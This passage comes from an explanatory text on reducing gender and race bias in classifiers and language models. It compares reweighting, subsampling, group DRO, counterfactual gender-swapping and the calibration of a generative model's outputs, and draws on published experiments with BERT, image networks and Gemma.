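Such a network can always reach zero training error by learning a general rule and memorising the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues propose that training favours the rule with the fewest exceptions. In the invented set of 590 surgeons and 410 nurses, guessing the job from gender is wrong for 100 people. If the best rule based on medical content is wrong for 150 people (15%), the gender rule requires less memorising. A network that learns the gender rule and memorises its 100 exceptions fits the training set perfectly but misclassifies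 new female surgeons and male nurses.

Reweighting does not change the number of exceptions, which stays at 100 for gender and 150 for content. Once the network fits everyone, each error is close to zero, so multiplying it by 5 makes little difference. Subsampling within labels leaves 118 surgeons and 82 nurses. The gender rule is now wrong for 100 of the 200 people and the content rule for only 30, so training now favors the content rule.

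Which rule the model learns depends on the share of people in the data who fit the shortcut (90% here) and on how clear the shortcut is compared with the real evidence. If the content rule were wrong for only 5% of people, it would have 50 exceptions, and the model would learn it even without balancing.

Sagawa and colleagues ran simulations with 3,000 examples, varying the majority's share of the data and how clear the shortcut was compared with the real evidence. When the majority share was 90% and the shortcut was much clearer than the real evidence, the best small model had an error rate of 28.5% in its worst group, compared with about 55% for very large models. When the groups were equal in size, larger models did better than small ones.

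They found the same pattern in photographs of celebrities. The task was to recognise blond hair, and blond men were rare. With reweighting, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group, and the largest ones misclassified more than 60%. Subsampling to equal numbers for each combination of hair colour and gender kept only 3.4% of the photographs, but a large network trained on them misclassified 15.1% of the worst group. Its average error of 11.1% was no worse than the small network's 11.3%.

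A linear model makes the argument exact. Besides one feature for the real evidence and one for the shortcut, it has many random features that it can use to memorise individual examples. Among all the solutions that fit the training data, training ends at the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. For models that rely on only one of the two features, Sagawa and colleagues prove that

smallest sum using the shortcut ≤ a + b × (number of exceptions) / s

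smallest sum using the real evidence ≥ c × (number of examples) / s

where a, b and c are constants and s is the strength of the random features. When exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut gives the smaller sum. Reweighting has no effect, because the solution is the same whatever the weights. The formal theorem covers an extreme case, in which at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples fit the shortcut. A large model then gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong, while a small reweighted model can stay below a quarter.

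### Later tests with BERT

Sagawa and colleagues did not test language models, but Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) did in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They fine-tuned BERT on two datasets from the compression tests, MultiNLI (sentence pairs) and CivilComments (online comments). They reweighted by drawing rare examples more often. The table shows accuracy in the worst group.

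| Training data | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Equal labels, reweighted | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Equal labels, subsampled | 64.9% | 51.2% |
| Equal pairs, reweighted | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Equal pairs, subsampled | 68.9% | 71.8% |

Subsampling to equal pairs did as well as reweighting, even though it kept only about 4% of the MultiNLI examples and 19% of the comments. It was not clearly better than reweighting, although it had been for large image networks. One reason may be that Idrissi and colleagues tuned each method carefully, trying 50 combinations of settings and stopping training when accuracy in the worst group was highest on separate validation data.

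LaBonte and colleagues trained BERT on CivilComments for much longer, with standard settings, and balanced only the labels, not the groups. Whether they reweighted toxic comments or sampled them repeatedly, accuracy in the worst group collapsed during training and ended up no better than without balancing. They believe the network overfitted the small set of examples it saw repeatedly, much as Sagawa and colleagues' argument would predict. Stopping early seemed to prevent the collapse. So did a compromise that discards part of the larger class and then samples the smaller class more often. This compromise outperformed both reweighting and subsampling on this dataset.

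Reweighting can work for language models, but it relies more than subsampling on group labels for choosing the settings. In Idrissi and colleagues' tests on two text and two image datasets, choosing the settings without group labels lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 17.2 points for reweighting and 10.4 for subsampling. A small validation set with group labels may therefore be more useful than group labels for the entire training set.

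Group distributionally robust optimization, which keeps shifting weight to the group with the highest current error, sometimes does better than balancing. It reached 78.0% on MultiNLI, 8.4 points above the best balancing method, but on CivilComments it reached 69.9%, slightly below balancing by pairs.

### What balancing costs

Rare occupations with a skewed gender ratio lose the largest share of their biographies when the data is balanced. In Leteno and colleagues' data, balancing the paralegals by gender cuts their biographies from about 956 to about 302 and discards four out of five of the women's. Professors lose only a tenth of their biographies, so the number of professors per paralegal rises from 73 to 208.

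Reweighting keeps all 956 paralegals, but an average that gives both genders equal weight is only about as precise as one based on 509 equally weighted people, because precision is still limited by having only 151 men. For F women and M men, the equivalent number of equally weighted people is about 4FM/(F + M).

Balancing soon becomes impossible as the number of attributes grows. Subsampling cuts every combination of attributes to the size of the smallest one. If the rarest of the 30 combinations of gender, race and age considered earlier contained two paralegals, only 60 of the 956 would remain. If it contained none, subsampling would remove everyone, and the formula for the weights would divide by zero.

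Many datasets also lack group labels. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, wanted to correct for gender and economic status together, but only 28% of the biographies in Bias in Bios had labels for both. At that rate, about 268 of the 956 paralegals would be usable. With adversarial training, the main model can still learn from every biography, because only the second network needs the group labels. The researchers note, however, that this gives a worse balance between accuracy and fairness.

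### The gap that remains

Some unequal treatment remains after balancing. Leteno and colleagues found an average equalized odds difference of 0.13, and the encoder can still pass gender information to the classification layer.

Han and colleagues tried reversing the original skew in the tweets instead of just removing it. When they aimed for "Black" labels on 40% of the happy tweets rather than 50%, the gap after reweighting fell from 21.5 to 11.3 points and accuracy rose slightly. They chose 40% because it gave the best results on the test set, so the improvement may be smaller on new data.

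In another experiment, the classifier received each tweet's race label as an input and had a separate part of the network for each group. On the skewed data, this raised the gap from 31.0 to 65.2 points. With reweighting, the same network had a gap of 13.8 points, smaller than with reweighting but no label. Balanced data apparently let the network learn how each group expresses happiness without treating race as evidence of happiness. However, developers must know each person's race to use this model.

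A further reason for the remaining gap is that equal numbers do not guarantee equal errors. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, prove this for linear regression with one model for two groups. Limited data make the model's coefficients slightly wrong, and they calculate how much this adds to each group's error. With a single feature x, and if its distribution in each group is known,

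expected extra error for a group = (average of x² in the group) × (average squared error of the coefficient)

The coefficient is the same for everyone, so the extra error differs between the groups only because x does. Suppose x is years of experience and the average of x² is four times as high for men as for women. The extra error is then four times as high for men, even if the training data contain equal numbers of men and women. If x had the same distribution in both groups, the extra error would be the same for both, even if one group were much larger.

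When collecting data, too, an equal split between groups is not always best. If both groups matter equally and have similar features, but outcomes vary twice as much around the prediction in one group, Fallah and colleagues' rule is to collect about twice as many examples from that group. When researchers must also estimate the distribution of the features, and the groups need very different models, the best split is closer to equal. These results concern squared errors in a simple model, so they do not show how many male paralegals to include in BERT's training data.

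### Adding gender-swapped copies

Counterfactual augmentation keeps every biography and adds a copy with the gendered words swapped, such as "he" for "she" and "husband" for "wife". The made-up collection would grow to 2,000 biographies, with 80 female and 80 male nurses, and the occupations would keep their relative sizes. As reported earlier, counterfactual augmentation removed most of RoBERTa's bias on WinoBias, mainly by changing the encoder.

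Swapping and subsampling remove different clues. In an earlier example, "family" appeared in 19% of the nurses' biographies and 11% of the surgeons' because women used the word more often. Subsampling within labels brings both figures to 15%, so the word no longer helps predict the job. Swapping makes "she" useless as a clue but keeps the ordinary words that go with it. Each copy still contains "family", so the figures stay at 19% and 11%.

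The added biographies of male nurses are women's biographies with the pronouns changed. If men tend to describe nursing differently or work in other specialties, the model won't learn that from the copies. Some copies will be false or implausible, such as a biography of a man who attended a women's college.

A related method, counterfactual substitution, swaps words in some of the texts instead of adding copies. In *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020) fine-tuned BERT on GAP after such a substitution to reduce the model's links between gender and professions. Their measure of these links worked for English but not for German, which marks gender on many more words. A swap in German would also have to change articles, adjectives and job titles.

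### Balancing what a generative model writes

For generative models, developers can set a target for the outputs instead of the training data. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) did this with Google's 9-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-9B-IT in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*. The lawyer was female in only 18% of the model's children's stories about a lawyer, although women made up 41% of American attorneys in 2024. Asking for male and female characters with equal probability in the prompt reduced the imbalance but left it substantial.

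They then fine-tuned the model on its own stories. Each story scored 1 for a female character, −1 for a male one and 0 if the gender was unclear, and training minimised

loss = (average score)² + λ × (distance from the original model)

added up over the professions. The second term discourages other changes to the model's writing. This greatly reduced the imbalance for the professions used in training, with no visible loss of quality in the stories. Of six other professions, however, four improved and two became more imbalanced.

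Jiang and colleagues' fine-tuning on equal numbers of women and men also brought outputs much closer to equality. Neither experiment tested whether the models became better at recognising female surgeons or male nurses. A model could mention male and female lawyers equally often and still use "she" as evidence when inferring someone's occupation from a real biography.
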